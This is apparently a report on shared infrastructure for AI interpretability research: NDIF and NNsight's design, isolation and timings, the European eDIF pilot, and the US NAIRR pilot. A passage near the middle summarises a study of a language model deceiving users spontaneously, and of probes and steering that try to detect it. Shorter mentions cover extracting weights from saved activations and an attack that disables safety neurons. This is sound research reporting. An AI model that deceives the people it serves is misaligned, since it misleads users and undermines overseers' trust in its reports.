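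Reads and writes must not create circular dependencies. For every getter (*v<sub>i</sub>*, *a*′<sub>*j*</sub>) and setter (*v*′<sub>*k*</sub>, *a<sub>l</sub>*), there must be no directed path from *a<sub>l</sub>* to *v<sub>i</sub>* or from *v*′<sub>*k*</sub> to *a*′<sub>*j*</sub>. The first half means that the operation a researcher writes into must not help produce the value the researcher reads. Copying the output of layer 20 into layer 10 breaks this rule, because layer 20 depends on layer 10, which would then need layer 20's output. The second half excludes the same kind of loop inside the researcher's own graph. To move a late value to an early layer, a researcher has to run the model twice, saving the value from the first run and inserting it in the second.

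The condition has to apply to each intervention separately. In the neuron example, the code writes into layer 16 and later reads the model's final output, which depends on layer 16. The experiment is still sound because the saved output never flows back into the model.

The team reports that the graph supports 217 basic PyTorch operations and can express any experiment that ordinary hooks can, including those that read or alter gradients. Because the graph is data, a researcher can store it, track its versions and send it to another group, which can run it on the same hosted model without rebuilding anything.

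### What later versions changed

The library has since moved away from recording a graph, but the code researchers write has hardly changed. The documentation for version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight* says the library copies the source code inside the tracing block and executes it in a worker thread, which runs alongside the main program. When the code accesses a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model has computed it, then continues with the actual values. The page for version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, also describes ordinary Python that runs interleaved with the model.

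This makes some experiments easier to write, such as changing layer 20 only if a value in layer 10 exceeds a threshold. In the recorded version, an ordinary `if` statement couldn't test that value because it ran on the laptop before the value existed. In the newer version, the value exists by the time the code reaches the statement.

The newer method requires code to read layers in the order the model runs them. Code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, because layer 2 has already run. The older method recorded the whole graph before the model started, so a researcher could list two unrelated readings in either order. The newer method also requires the server to run Python written by strangers, which affects how safely they can share a model.

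### Many users in one copy

The original design keeps users from interfering with one another. NNsight attaches its hooks for a single run and then removes them, so one person's change to layer 16 is gone before the next request begins. Users who want to work with the weights get a copy and cannot alter the originals. To write a request, a researcher has to fetch the model's skeleton from Hugging Face, where most developers publish open-weight models. Some developers there approve each user first, so their approval also controls access through NDIF.

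Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare the design with Garçon, a tool that Anthropic built for its own researchers and described in 2021. Garçon also lets people inspect and modify models on a remote cluster, but it runs whatever code they write. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that this makes it unsafe for two people to use the same copy, so each user has to start a separate one. An intervention graph is safer in this respect because the server receives a list of operations, not a program.

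That contrast is weaker today. The documentation for NDIF's server software, version 0.1.3 (November 2026), describes a server that runs code submitted by users. Code from a trusted request runs in the same process as the model and its weights. Code from an untrusted request runs in its own process if the installation supports this, which some of the standard ones do not. The documentation warns that even a separate process is "not a security boundary". By default the server has no user accounts and trusts any request not marked as untrusted. These defaults suit a laboratory that runs a server for itself, and the documentation tells operators to set up accounts before giving anyone else access.

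Because the weights of open-weight models are public, the main danger is that one user's code disrupts another's work or reads their data. Isolation would matter more for a closed model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt the same approach to offer internal access while keeping their weights secret. A company that did so would need stronger isolation than the current software guarantees. It would also have to limit what users may save, because many steps in a network multiply their input by a matrix of weights, and anyone who can save enough inputs and outputs of such a step can work out the matrix by solving linear equations.

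A supercomputer centre avoids these problems by giving each project its own machines for a time. The researcher loads the model and has sole use of the GPUs, even while reading results or fixing a bug. *The Fabric*, NDIF's introduction for prospective users, contrasts these coarse blocks of time with tasks that may last a fraction of a second on a model that is already loaded.

Petals, released by an international group of researchers, instead splits a large model across volunteers' GPUs. Each volunteer holds a few layers, and a prompt passes from one machine to the next. Researchers run any custom code on their own computers, so nobody else has to trust it, but the model's internal values have to travel to the researcher's computer and back each time the code intervenes.

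| | Copies of the model | Where the researcher's code runs | What crosses the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer allocation | One for each project | On the project's own machines | Nothing during the experiment |
| Garçon | One for each user | On the company's cluster | Instructions and results |
| Petals | One, spread over volunteers' machines | On the researcher's computer | Internal values, out and back |
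| NDIF | One for all users | On the server | The experiment and the saved results |

Programs such as vLLM, which many organisations use to serve language models quickly, also let thousands of people share one copy of a model. On their own, they offer only black-box access, but NNsight can now run interventions on a model that vLLM is serving.

NDIF's code is open, so other institutions can build their own version. *eDIF* (2025) reports a European feasibility study that used machines at the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg, with technical advice from the NDIF team.

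### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first compared NNsight with three other libraries on one machine with four H100s, without NDIF. They measured how long each library took to load each of three models, of 1.5 to about 8 billion parameters, and to do activation patching on 32 sentences. The sentences test whether a model can work out who receives something. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to somebody, who must be Mary.

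On Llama 3.1 8B, patching took NNsight 0.34 seconds and the others between 0.33 and 0.35. Loading took 6.0 seconds with NNsight, 4.5 and 5.7 with two of the others, and 20.6 with TransformerLens, probably because TransformerLens converts the weights to its standard form. *TDHook* (2025), a paper on a competing library, also found that this conversion uses extra memory, which scales poorly with model size. TransformerLens was also nearly three times slower than the rest at patching the smallest model, but not the two larger ones. The team concluded that people with their own GPUs should choose a library for its features rather than its speed.

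Tests by other groups are less favourable to NNsight. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) measured how much libraries slow a model down when they record its internal values. With a limited set of recording points, NNsight added an average of 39 per cent to the running time. With seven points in every layer (224 in Llama 3.1 8B), it added 62 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for plain PyTorch hooks. NNsight also ran out of memory on a 14-billion-parameter model processing 64 texts at once. The paper's own tool added about 4 per cent to the running time.

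*OrigaMI* (2026) tested steering, in which researchers push a model's internal values in a chosen direction while it generates text. NNsight and TransformerLens both took much longer per token than vLLM, which has been optimised for years. Both papers promote rival systems, so their tests may favour the cases where NNsight does worst, but their results are still compatible with the original ones. A library's overhead matters little when an experiment touches one layer, but becomes noticeable when it records hundreds of points or generates long texts. On a shared server, the extra time also delays users further down the queue.

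#### Private copy against NDIF

The team then compared a private copy on the same machine with remote execution through NDIF. They used OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022 in many sizes, and repeated the patching task. The times are in seconds:

| OPT model | Loading, private | Patching, private | Set-up, NDIF | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
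| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 30 billion | 11.34 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.30 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

Loading time on the private machine grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF it stayed under half a second because the service had loaded the model before the test began. Communication between the laptop and the server slowed patching. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe this delay as roughly constant. It was between about 0.3 and 0.6 seconds for every model up to 30 billion parameters and reached 0.85 seconds at 66 billion.

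They report that remote execution was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. That can only be true of loading and patching together, since patching alone was slower through NDIF at every size. Adding the loading and patching times for each method puts the crossover a little earlier, at 1.3 billion parameters.

NDIF's time advantage over a private copy shrinks as a researcher runs the model more times. Loading a private copy of OPT 66B takes about 23 seconds longer than connecting to NDIF, but each run afterwards is 0.85 seconds faster, so the private copy takes less total time after about 27 separate runs. For Llama 3.1 70B, which took 44 seconds to load, the same calculation gives about 114 runs. Sending many runs to NDIF in one session postpones that point, because the communication delay occurs only once.

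Saving half a minute of loading is a minor benefit. The timings assume the researcher already has a machine with four H100s, so they leave out the days that some academics wait for GPUs. NDIF also saves them that wait, as long as its own queue is short.

#### Petals against NDIF

To compare NDIF with Petals, the team ran a private instance of each system on a server with one 48 GB GPU, connected at about 60 megabytes per second. The two systems performed about equally when they only ran the model and returned its final internal values, but NDIF was significantly faster on activation patching.

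A rough calculation shows why. Llama 3.1 8B passes 4,096 numbers per token from one layer to the next. For 32 sentences of 20 tokens in 16-bit precision, that comes to 5.2 megabytes, which takes nearly 0.09 seconds to cross such a network. Petals has to send these values to the researcher and back. NDIF changes them on the server, where it can also calculate the measure of interest, such as how strongly the model prefers one name to the other, and return just 32 numbers.

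The test favours experiments that end in a small result. A researcher who wants all the internal values for a large collection of text would have to download them over the network from either system. The test also used a single server, so it left out the delays Petals would have when passing values between volunteers. It also left out the main attraction of Petals, which is that people can pool small GPUs to run a model none of them could hold alone.

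### What a shared copy saves

Llama 3.1 405B needs sixteen H100s across two servers. Keeping it loaded all year takes 16 × 8,760 = 140,160 GPU-hours, which costs about €280,000 at the €2 per GPU-hour used earlier. Ten groups that each keep a private copy need 160 GPUs and €2.8 million. If they share one copy, they need sixteen GPUs in total, and each group pays €28,000. Sharing a copy among *n* groups divides the cost per group by *n*, whatever the price of a GPU-hour.

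The saving exists because a private copy is idle most of the time, while its owner writes code or thinks about results. It ends when the shared copy has no idle time left. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how this limit begins to take effect by simulating between 1 and 100 users sending short requests to one copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users and became less predictable. A simple queue also produces a linear rise, since if *n* people send requests at the same time and each request takes *s* seconds, the median wait is about *n* × *s* / 2.

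Real users spread their requests out, which helps considerably. Suppose that a request occupies the 405-billion-parameter model for 10 seconds on average and that each group sends one every five minutes. Both numbers are only for illustration. Each group then keeps the model busy for a thirtieth of the time. The standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and random request lengths gives the average time from sending a request to receiving the answer as

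*T* = *s* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *s* is the average length of a request and *ρ* is the fraction of the time that the model is busy.

| Groups sharing one copy | Model busy | Average response time | Cost per group per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent | 10 seconds | €280,000 |
| 10 | 33 per cent | 15 seconds | €28,000 |
| 20 | 67 per cent | 30 seconds | €14,000 |
| 27 | 90 per cent | 100 seconds | €10,400 |
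| 30 | 100 per cent | Grows without limit | – |

Increasing the number of groups sharing a model from one to twenty cuts the cost per group by 95 per cent and adds 20 seconds to each request. Adding seven more groups saves little money and more than triples the response time, so the host would do better to load a second copy of the model.

Fewer groups can share a model when each uses it heavily. Three groups that each keep it busy for a quarter of the time bring it to 75 per cent use. A group that records a model's internals over millions of documents may need the GPUs continuously, so sharing saves it nothing. In a single queue, an hour-long job can also delay a ten-second request by an hour, so the host has to limit the length of jobs or run long ones on a separate copy of the model.

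Renting GPUs by the hour is a fairer comparison for the shared copy than a private copy that runs all year. Twenty groups sharing one permanent copy each pay for 438 hours a year, or a little over eight hours a week. A group that needs the model for less time than that would spend less by renting sixteen GPUs only when needed, if a provider had two connected servers free and someone in the group could make the model run across them. The fabric can save money in a similar way, because its server software can load a model when the first request for it arrives and remove it later. At the loading speed the team measured for Llama 3.1 70B, the first user of the 405-billion-parameter model would wait about four minutes.

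The shared copy could also do more work in the same time. A GPU processes several prompts together much faster than one after another, but the system Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested ran each user's request in a separate pass through the model. They planned to combine requests from different users in one pass, giving each user certain rows of the batch. The current NNsight library already combines several prompts from the same user, but the server's November 2026 documentation still describes a queue.

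## What the National Deep Inference Fabric can host and what it has been used for

In 2024 the US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University to build the fabric for American researchers. Eleni Miltsakaki, the programme director responsible for the grant, said the fabric would help researchers explore what keeps large language models safe and secure.

NSF releases the money in stages. The grant runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to the award record in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NSF first released $1,609,400, and the total had reached $6,191,643 by August 2025, about a third of the way through the term. That is 69 per cent of the announced sum. Neither NSF nor Northeastern appears to have announced funding beyond April 2028. A student starting a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 would have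 more than three years left when the grant ends.

### The hardware

The GPUs belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The 2024 plans were to use DeltaAI, a cluster that NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* described as about to launch. In their 2025 paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues called DeltaAI the main hardware. NDIF now names Delta, an older NCSA system.

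An unofficial copy of NDIF's front page from June 2026 lists one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four A40s each, 32 GPUs in all. NDIF's own hardware page confirms that the service uses H200 and A40 servers on Delta but gives no numbers, so the count depends on the copy. The count is plausible, since NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* lists eight such H200 servers and 100 such A40 servers.

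The facility is small in terms of peak speed. An H200 matches an H100, and an A40 reaches about 15 per cent of one, so the 32 GPUs supply roughly 12 H100-equivalents. That is about six times what the typical respondent to the Brown survey could use, but the service is open to the whole country. The facility's advantage is memory. Each H200 has 141 GB, according to NCSA's *Delta*, so the eight hold 1,128 GB. The A40s have 48 GB each, or 192 GB per server.

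### Which models fit at once

The June 2026 copy labels each of its four models "hot" or "warm":

| Model | Released | Memory for the weights | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 16 GB | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 140 GB | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 810 GB | Warm |
| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) | January 2025 | 671 GB in 8-bit precision | Warm |

The page doesn't define the labels. "Hot" probably means that the model is already on the GPUs, and "warm" that the server loads it on request. The memory requirements fit this reading. Llama 3.1 70B fits on one A40 server and the 8-billion-parameter model on a single A40, so NDIF can keep both loaded without using the H200s. Llama 3.1 405B takes 72 per cent of the H200 server's GPU memory. R1 would need 1,342 GB in 16-bit precision, more than that server has, but its developer published most of the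 weights in 8-bit form. Even in that form, R1 and Llama 3.1 405B together need 1,481 GB, so only one of them can be on the H200s at a time. The server also has about 2,000 GB of ordinary memory, enough to hold both sets of weights, so it could copy either one to the GPUs when a request arrives.

Users can also request other models. In September 2025 NDIF announced that a future release would let users load any model from Hugging Face, and it recruited researchers for a pilot. By April 2026 NDIF was offering models on demand on its front page, including training checkpoints. The examples included GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B from August 2025, and an image generator.

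Every model loaded this way still has to fit in the server's memory. In 16-bit precision, the H200 server can hold at most about 560 billion parameters, which would leave no room for the text being processed. Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4 needs 2,000 GB at that precision. In 8-bit precision, its weights would leave 128 GB free, so it might run, but with rounded internal values.

The list also names the base versions of the Llama models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Most safety questions concern models that have had this training. NDIF has hosted at least one of them, the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B, which was used in the deception study described below.

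### What the age of the models means for safety findings

The three Llama models are more than two years old, and R1 is nearly two. Other services have moved to newer models. Jetstream, a US academic research cloud, removed Llama 3.3 70B in May 2025 and R1 in May 2026. Its *Inference Service Overview* now includes Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The commercial host DigitalOcean retired Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers in August 2026 (*Release Note*, 2026). DeepInfra, another commercial host, lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro in its *Current status*.

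Memory doesn't explain all of the lag. Qwen3.8-27B needs 54 GB, which fits on two A40s, so a researcher could probably load it on demand if NNsight works with its architecture.

A model's age matters less for developing a method than for establishing a fact about current systems. A researcher can build a better lie detector on Llama 3.1 and try it on other models later, but a finding that Llama 3.1 lies in certain situations is weak evidence about models trained very differently. Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length before answering, and of the four listed models only R1 had that training.

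Negative results are especially hard to interpret. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes an attempt to repeat an Anthropic experiment by Lindsey (2026). In the original, researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude, Anthropic's model, and asked whether it noticed anything, which it sometimes did. The replication tested whether large models generally have this ability after standard post-training, and Llama did not show it. This may be because the ability depends on how Anthropic trains Claude, because a model from 2024 isn't capable enough, or because the test covered only two concepts.

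That replication used eight rented H100s and 8-bit weights, the only affordable way to fit the model. NDIF's H200 server could have held it in 16-bit precision.

Keeping old models has an advantage too, because researchers can still repeat earlier experiments on them after commercial hosts have dropped them.

### Who may use it

Access is free. NDIF's *Get Started* describes the models as open for public use, but the hardware page limits the NSF-funded machines to research and educational users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone can still run NNsight on their own GPUs.

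The grant also pays for training. NDIF works with the Public Interest Technology University Network, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges, on workshops and course materials. The team has published tutorials that reproduce the main figures of recent interpretability papers, so a student can start from a working experiment. Since October 2025, it has offered a public test version of Workbench, a website for exploring models as large as Llama 3.1 405B without writing code. Workbench should mostly help people outside computer science and students in their first weeks, because research projects soon need operations that a website doesn't offer.

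### What the usage figures count

According to the June 2026 copy, NDIF and NNsight have contributed to more than 110 papers published at leading conferences. For some of those papers, researchers may have used only NNsight, on their own machines.

Two earlier pages suggest that the count of more than 110 papers is broad. In April 2026, NDIF's "Research Using NDIF" page gave a total of 32 papers. The increase over about two months probably reflects a different way of counting. A copy of NDIF's GitHub page from the same month lists a program that catalogues papers "citing or using NDIF/NNsight". If the larger figure comes from that program, it may include papers that only mention the software. On its April front page, NDIF also claimed more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations, without defining either. Citations are a poor measure of use, since papers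 on rival tools cite NNsight too.

The number of conference papers with remote experiments is therefore probably well below 110, although the total may also miss preprints that used the fabric. A count of active remote users, or of GPU-hours by model, would measure remote use directly.

### Safety research on the hosted models

The clearest example is *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, September 2026). Luikham, an independent researcher with no access to university machines, ran the experiments on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and thanks NDIF for access to the hosted models.

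Building a lie detector for language models requires examples of lying, and the easiest way to get them is to tell the model to lie. However, a model that deceives in use does so without being told to. Luikham tested whether the two kinds of deception look the same inside the model. Every scenario contained a true fact and a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and a second language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether the model had deceived.

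Luikham then trained probes on the internal values at layer 35 and tested each kind on both sets of answers. Balanced accuracy weights honest and deceptive answers equally, so guessing scores 50 per cent:

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 100 per cent | 89 per cent |
| Spontaneous deception | 98 per cent | 93 per cent |

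Luikham's best arrangement, which reached 89 per cent, trained the probe on the last token of the prompt and applied it to the answer. The gap between 89 and 93 per cent became much larger when the probes had to distinguish fabrication from omission. A probe trained on instructed deception then identified only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions, though it labelled nearly all honest answers correctly. A company that trained such a detector on instructed lies could get excellent test scores and still miss most of the cases it cared about.

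In the second half of the study, Luikham calculated the average difference between the model's internal values for deceptive and honest answers, then added or subtracted this "direction" while the model wrote. Subtracting the direction calculated from instructed deception made 97 per cent of the spontaneous fabrications honest, compared with 86 per cent for the direction calculated from spontaneous deception. Random directions of the same size did so for 35 per cent, so part of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model. The samples were small, and the first two percentages match 28 and 25 cases out of 29.

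The directions that changed behaviour best came from the last token of the prompt, but a probe for spontaneous deception trained and tested at that token scored 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. Luikham warns that the results come from one model and that another model wrote the scenarios. The judge agreed with a human rater on 85 per cent of fabrications and 82 per cent of omissions in a check of 120 answers.

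Renting the two H100s the model needs would cost about €4 an hour, so the fabric probably saved this project mainly trouble rather than money.

A less certain example is a study of how models track people's beliefs. A poster that NDIF presented in 2026 lists theory of mind, the ability to represent other people's beliefs, among the subjects of research done with its tools. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) is probably the work it refers to, although the experiments may have run partly on the team's own GPUs. This research matters for safety because a system has to represent what a person knows to mislead them deliberately.

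The team wrote short stories in which two characters each change something, sometimes without seeing what the other does, and asked the models what one character believes. In the two versions of the task, Llama 3 70B Instruct answered 95 and 92 per cent of the questions correctly, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct 88 and 97 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 72 and 31 per cent. The team used activation patching between pairs of stories to work out how the two larger models reach their answers. The models tag each character, object and state with its order in the story, then use the tags to look back for the right state when a question arrives.

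The best argument for giving academics access to large models is that smaller models fail some tasks, and nobody can study how a model solves a task it fails. In this case, though, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, also scored above 80 per cent in both versions, and its weights need only 28 GB.

### The European pilot

Researchers in Germany built eDIF, a copy of the service, and tested it between 12 May and 25 June 2025. It ran mainly on a server at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences with eight 48 GB GPUs. The team accepted 16 people from seven countries out of 29 applicants, choosing those with interpretability experience whose experiments would fit on the machine.

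During the six-week pilot, requests rose from a handful a day to more than 700 on one day in the final week. According to *eDIF*, participants mostly used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model, both of which fit on a good desktop graphics card. They used the 70-billion-parameter model only occasionally. This may be because the pilot was short and people were still learning the tool, but it is a reason not to assume that every user of a shared service needs a very large model.

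The server software could not put two models on the same GPU, so GPT-2, whose weights take up a quarter of a gigabyte, occupied a whole 48 GB card. The 8-billion-parameter model used two cards and the largest used five, so three models filled the machine. The team also had to find each model's memory needs by trial and error, and models split across several GPUs sometimes crashed.

Users complained most about downloads. Fetching recorded internal values could take up to 30 minutes, and lost connections interrupted some experiments. About half of respondents estimated that the service had saved them 10 to 30 per cent of their time, and another third estimated 30 to 50 per cent. Few people responded, though, and the reported percentages are consistent with six respondents.

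The team also tried the software on a supercomputer at the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg, using eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB each. Moving from Nvidia to AMD chips needed only small changes. The supercomputer's rules were a bigger obstacle, because users get GPUs for a limited time and a shared model has to stay available. Europe's large public supercomputers work in a similar way, so they would have to set some machines aside to host such a service. At the end of the pilot, the team planned to keep the Ansbach server running for selected users and was negotiating for newer GPUs at Heilbronn University.

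### No closed models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of access to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation, so they want companies to adopt the National Deep Inference Fabric's design.

In the memo *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), NDIF director David Bau proposed a network of hosts that all accept the same kind of request. Some would be companies serving their own models, and others would be neutral third parties that both model developers and their customers could trust. To stop anyone from stealing a closed model, the host would limit how much data leaves its servers. If all users together could download 10 GB a day, for example, copying the 2,000 GB of a trillion-parameter model would take 200 days, giving the host time to notice.

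Bau argues that such a limit wouldn't hinder legitimate research, because users can analyze data on the server and download only the results. The European pilot gives some reason for doubt, since its users downloaded large sets of internal values, partly because the service couldn't yet train certain analysis tools remotely. One layer of Llama 3.1 405B produces about 33 kilobytes per token, so recording that layer for 25 million tokens yields as much data as the model's weights. Downloading it under the 10 GB daily limit would take 81 days. A company that adopted the design would have to run that analysis on its own GPUs or turn away the projects that need it.

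## The National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States

A project that trains its own models needs exclusive use of machines for weeks, which the National Deep Inference Fabric does not provide. American researchers without a large enough cluster can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). So far it exists only as a pilot, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has led since January 2024. Through a single application, researchers can request time on existing supercomputers, cloud credits and resources donated by companies. NSF built no new computers for the pilot.

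The pilot goes back to a 2020 law that told NSF and the White House to lead a task force on shared infrastructure for AI research. According to Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, the task force published its plan in January 2023 and suggested starting with a pilot. That October, President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI that gave NSF 90 days to launch one. President Trump later revoked the order, but the pilot continued, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. It has now run almost a year longer than the two years NSF had planned (Axios, 2024).

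### What researchers can apply for

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Michael, Middelkoop and Hart, 2026) lists the pilot's resources as of January 2026. Most of the hardware belongs to supercomputer centres at universities in Illinois, Texas, California, Pennsylvania and Indiana. One of their systems, Delta, also houses the inference fabric's GPUs. Companies contribute cloud time, software and credit for their AI models, but their offers change. In January, Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were providing cloud time, while the offers from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA were paused.

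The NAIRR pilot provides no money, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* requires applicants to already have funding for the research itself. A student whose supervisor has no grant therefore cannot use the pilot as a substitute for one.

Most researchers submit an ordinary research request, while teachers submit a separate type of request for university courses. A start-up request gives a team up to three months on one machine to test its code. A "deep partnership" pairs a research team with a company that wants to collaborate on the project.

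### From proposal to final report

Researchers qualify through their employer or university, which must be physically in the United States. Universities, nonprofits and government bodies are eligible, as are small companies with federal grants. US citizenship matters only for a few machines. The work must involve AI, either as the subject of study or as a tool for other research, such as designing proteins.

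The proposal may not exceed three pages. About one page explains the scientific goal, another estimates the computing needed, and the rest covers the team's experience and the help it will need from the computing centre. Michael and colleagues stress that the proposal is a request for machine time. The common mistakes they list include writing it like a grant proposal and failing to show how the estimate follows from the planned experiments.

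The pilot's example of a good estimate is for a university course in which 150 students each need a GPU for 10 hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 GPU-hours in total. The chosen system charges 32 units per hour for that type of machine, so the instructor requests 96,000 units. A safety group would do the same calculation for its experiments. O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU-hours to train one of their filtered models, so a group that wanted four variants of that size would need about 62,400 GPU-hours, plus a margin for failed runs.

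At least two reviewers read each proposal. They judge

- how well it fits the pilot's focus areas;
- whether the team is ready to start and likely to make progress soon;
- whether the method is feasible;
- whether the team needs what the pilot offers;
- the team's knowledge and experience;
- the estimate and the reasons given for it.

Reviews take place about once a month. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful proposals to machines, and it may cut the amount requested or move a project to a different system. Researchers who ask only for government-funded machines can have their proposal hidden from the companies, which could matter to a safety group that studies one of those companies' models.

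Applicants to the pilot hear the result within three months, and setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks. A doctoral student who needs GPUs for a conference paper therefore has to apply about four months before the experiments begin. Start-up requests, however, get a decision within two weeks. They also help teams without a cluster run the tests needed for a convincing full estimate.

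Researchers originally had six months to use an award and now have twelve. In its first call for proposals, the pilot asked for a two-paragraph update after one month, another after three months, and a three-page final report. The pilot publishes each project leader's name with a description of the project, and it requires open results. Open publication suits most safety research but is awkward for studies of new attacks on AI models, because researchers who find a serious attack often tell the developer first and withhold some details.

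### Safety's place in the pilot

The pilot's first call for proposals gave top priority to research on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as testing and validating AI systems, making models more interpretable, protecting them against adversarial attacks, and ensuring that they obey safety guarantees. Proposals on health care, the environment or education had second priority.

By January 2026 the pilot had six focus areas. The first covers AI methods that enable scientific discovery and "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". The other five concern automation in science, sensitive data, simulations, open-source tools and training people. The word "safety" appears in none of them. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* gives a different list, in which the first area mentions only scientific discovery. An interpretability project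 still fits the pilot's aims, but it no longer has priority over a project on battery materials.

NSF's published totals do not show how much of the pilot goes to safety. Safety projects could be counted from their descriptions, but the count would depend heavily on how safety research is defined. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists eight example topics. Only one, the safety and security of language models, is clearly safety research in the narrow sense. Another four, including deepfake detection and the protection of medical images, fit the broader category of secure and trustworthy AI. The other three apply AI to permafrost, aquatic science and crop pests.

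Safety's share of these topics is one in eight or five in eight, depending on the definition. A press release is a poor sample because its writers choose the topics that sound best, but it gives a rough starting point. If the narrower share held across the pilot's 800 or so research projects, about 100 would be on safety. The real number is probably lower, because only the first call gave safety priority. Demand also leans towards other fields. In early results from about 1,000 responses to a question on how people would use the resource, applying AI to another field accounted for 29 per cent of the answers and AI research of any kind for 22 per cent (Antypas, 2024, *Broadening Access to AI Resources*).

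#### Projects on language model safety

The largest safety award with a published size went to Chinmay Hegde of New York University. The university's engineering school announced that Hegde would get 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta for work on getting image-and-text models to follow safety rules. Using all the hours in six months would take 11 or 12 GPUs running day and night, while with the four GPUs that a typical academic can use, it would take about 17 months. At the €2 per GPU-hour used earlier, the award is worth €100,000. It would cover one or two training runs like those of Tice and colleagues, who used the faster H100.

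A group at the University of Utah received less than half as much, 20,000 hours on Delta, according to the university. The group studies compression, which makes language models smaller and cheaper to run but may damage what they learned in training. Bates later said the group's doctoral students were using the newer DeltaAI system to test whether compressed models remain accurate, robust and trustworthy.

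Papers from other groups show some of the pilot's results. *Deliberative alignment* trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained this way back to the base model, and uses this to make their answers safer without retraining. Its acknowledgements cite NAIRR award 240045. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), which shares an author with that paper and also credits the pilot, reports that intervening in the first few steps of a model's reasoning can restore safe behaviour. *NeuronGuard* (2026) addresses models whose safety training depends on a few neurons, which an attacker could switch off, by spreading the safety signal more widely. The work used two NAIRR awards.

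These acknowledgements do not give GPU-hours, so they cannot show how much computing a safety result takes. They do list the researchers' other support. The deliberative alignment paper also credits the US defence research agency DARPA, the Air Force, an NSF institute and a private company. For a group this well funded, the pilot probably adds to existing resources more than it makes the research possible.

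### What the Georgetown estimate measures

The best-known estimate of the pilot's computing power comes from Georgetown's CSET, which put the combined capacity of the six systems on offer in April 2024 at about 5,000 H100s. The pilot shared those systems with other users, and it awarded much less computing power than that.

CSET first added up the peak speeds of every processor in the six systems, using 16-bit arithmetic where possible, and got 3.77 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs per second. Dividing by 5,000 gives 754 trillion per H100, close to the rating of the slower version of that chip. The server version can reach about 989 trillion, which would reduce the total to about 3,800 H100s.

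The second step was to find out how much time projects had received. The pilot's list of projects showed 3.3 million GPU or node hours. A node is one server in a supercomputer, and on some systems it holds several GPUs, so the 3.3 million mixes different units. CSET set aside 750,000 hours that were not tied to any particular system. For each system it then calculated

FLOPs awarded = *F* × 3,600 × *h* / *n*,

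where *F* is the peak speed of the whole system, *h* the number of hours awarded and *n* the number of GPUs or nodes in it. Dividing *F* by *n* gives the speed of one unit, and 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The sum over all systems was about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs.

At 3.77 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs per second, the machines would take just under ten days to do the 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs awarded. That is about as much computing as 135 H100s would do running at full speed for a year. CSET says this is probably enough to train GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 once, but too little for GPT-4. It is also a little under half of what the Apertus team used to train its 70-billion-parameter model.

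Even that is generous, because CSET assumed that every chip would run at its peak speed. When Meta trained Llama 3, each H100 ran at only a little over half the speed that CSET's conversion implies. The older machines in the pilot would probably have done worse, since they were designed for scientific simulations. CSET also left out memory and the connections between chips. It notes that parts of Delta and another system, Lonestar6, were not available to the pilot.

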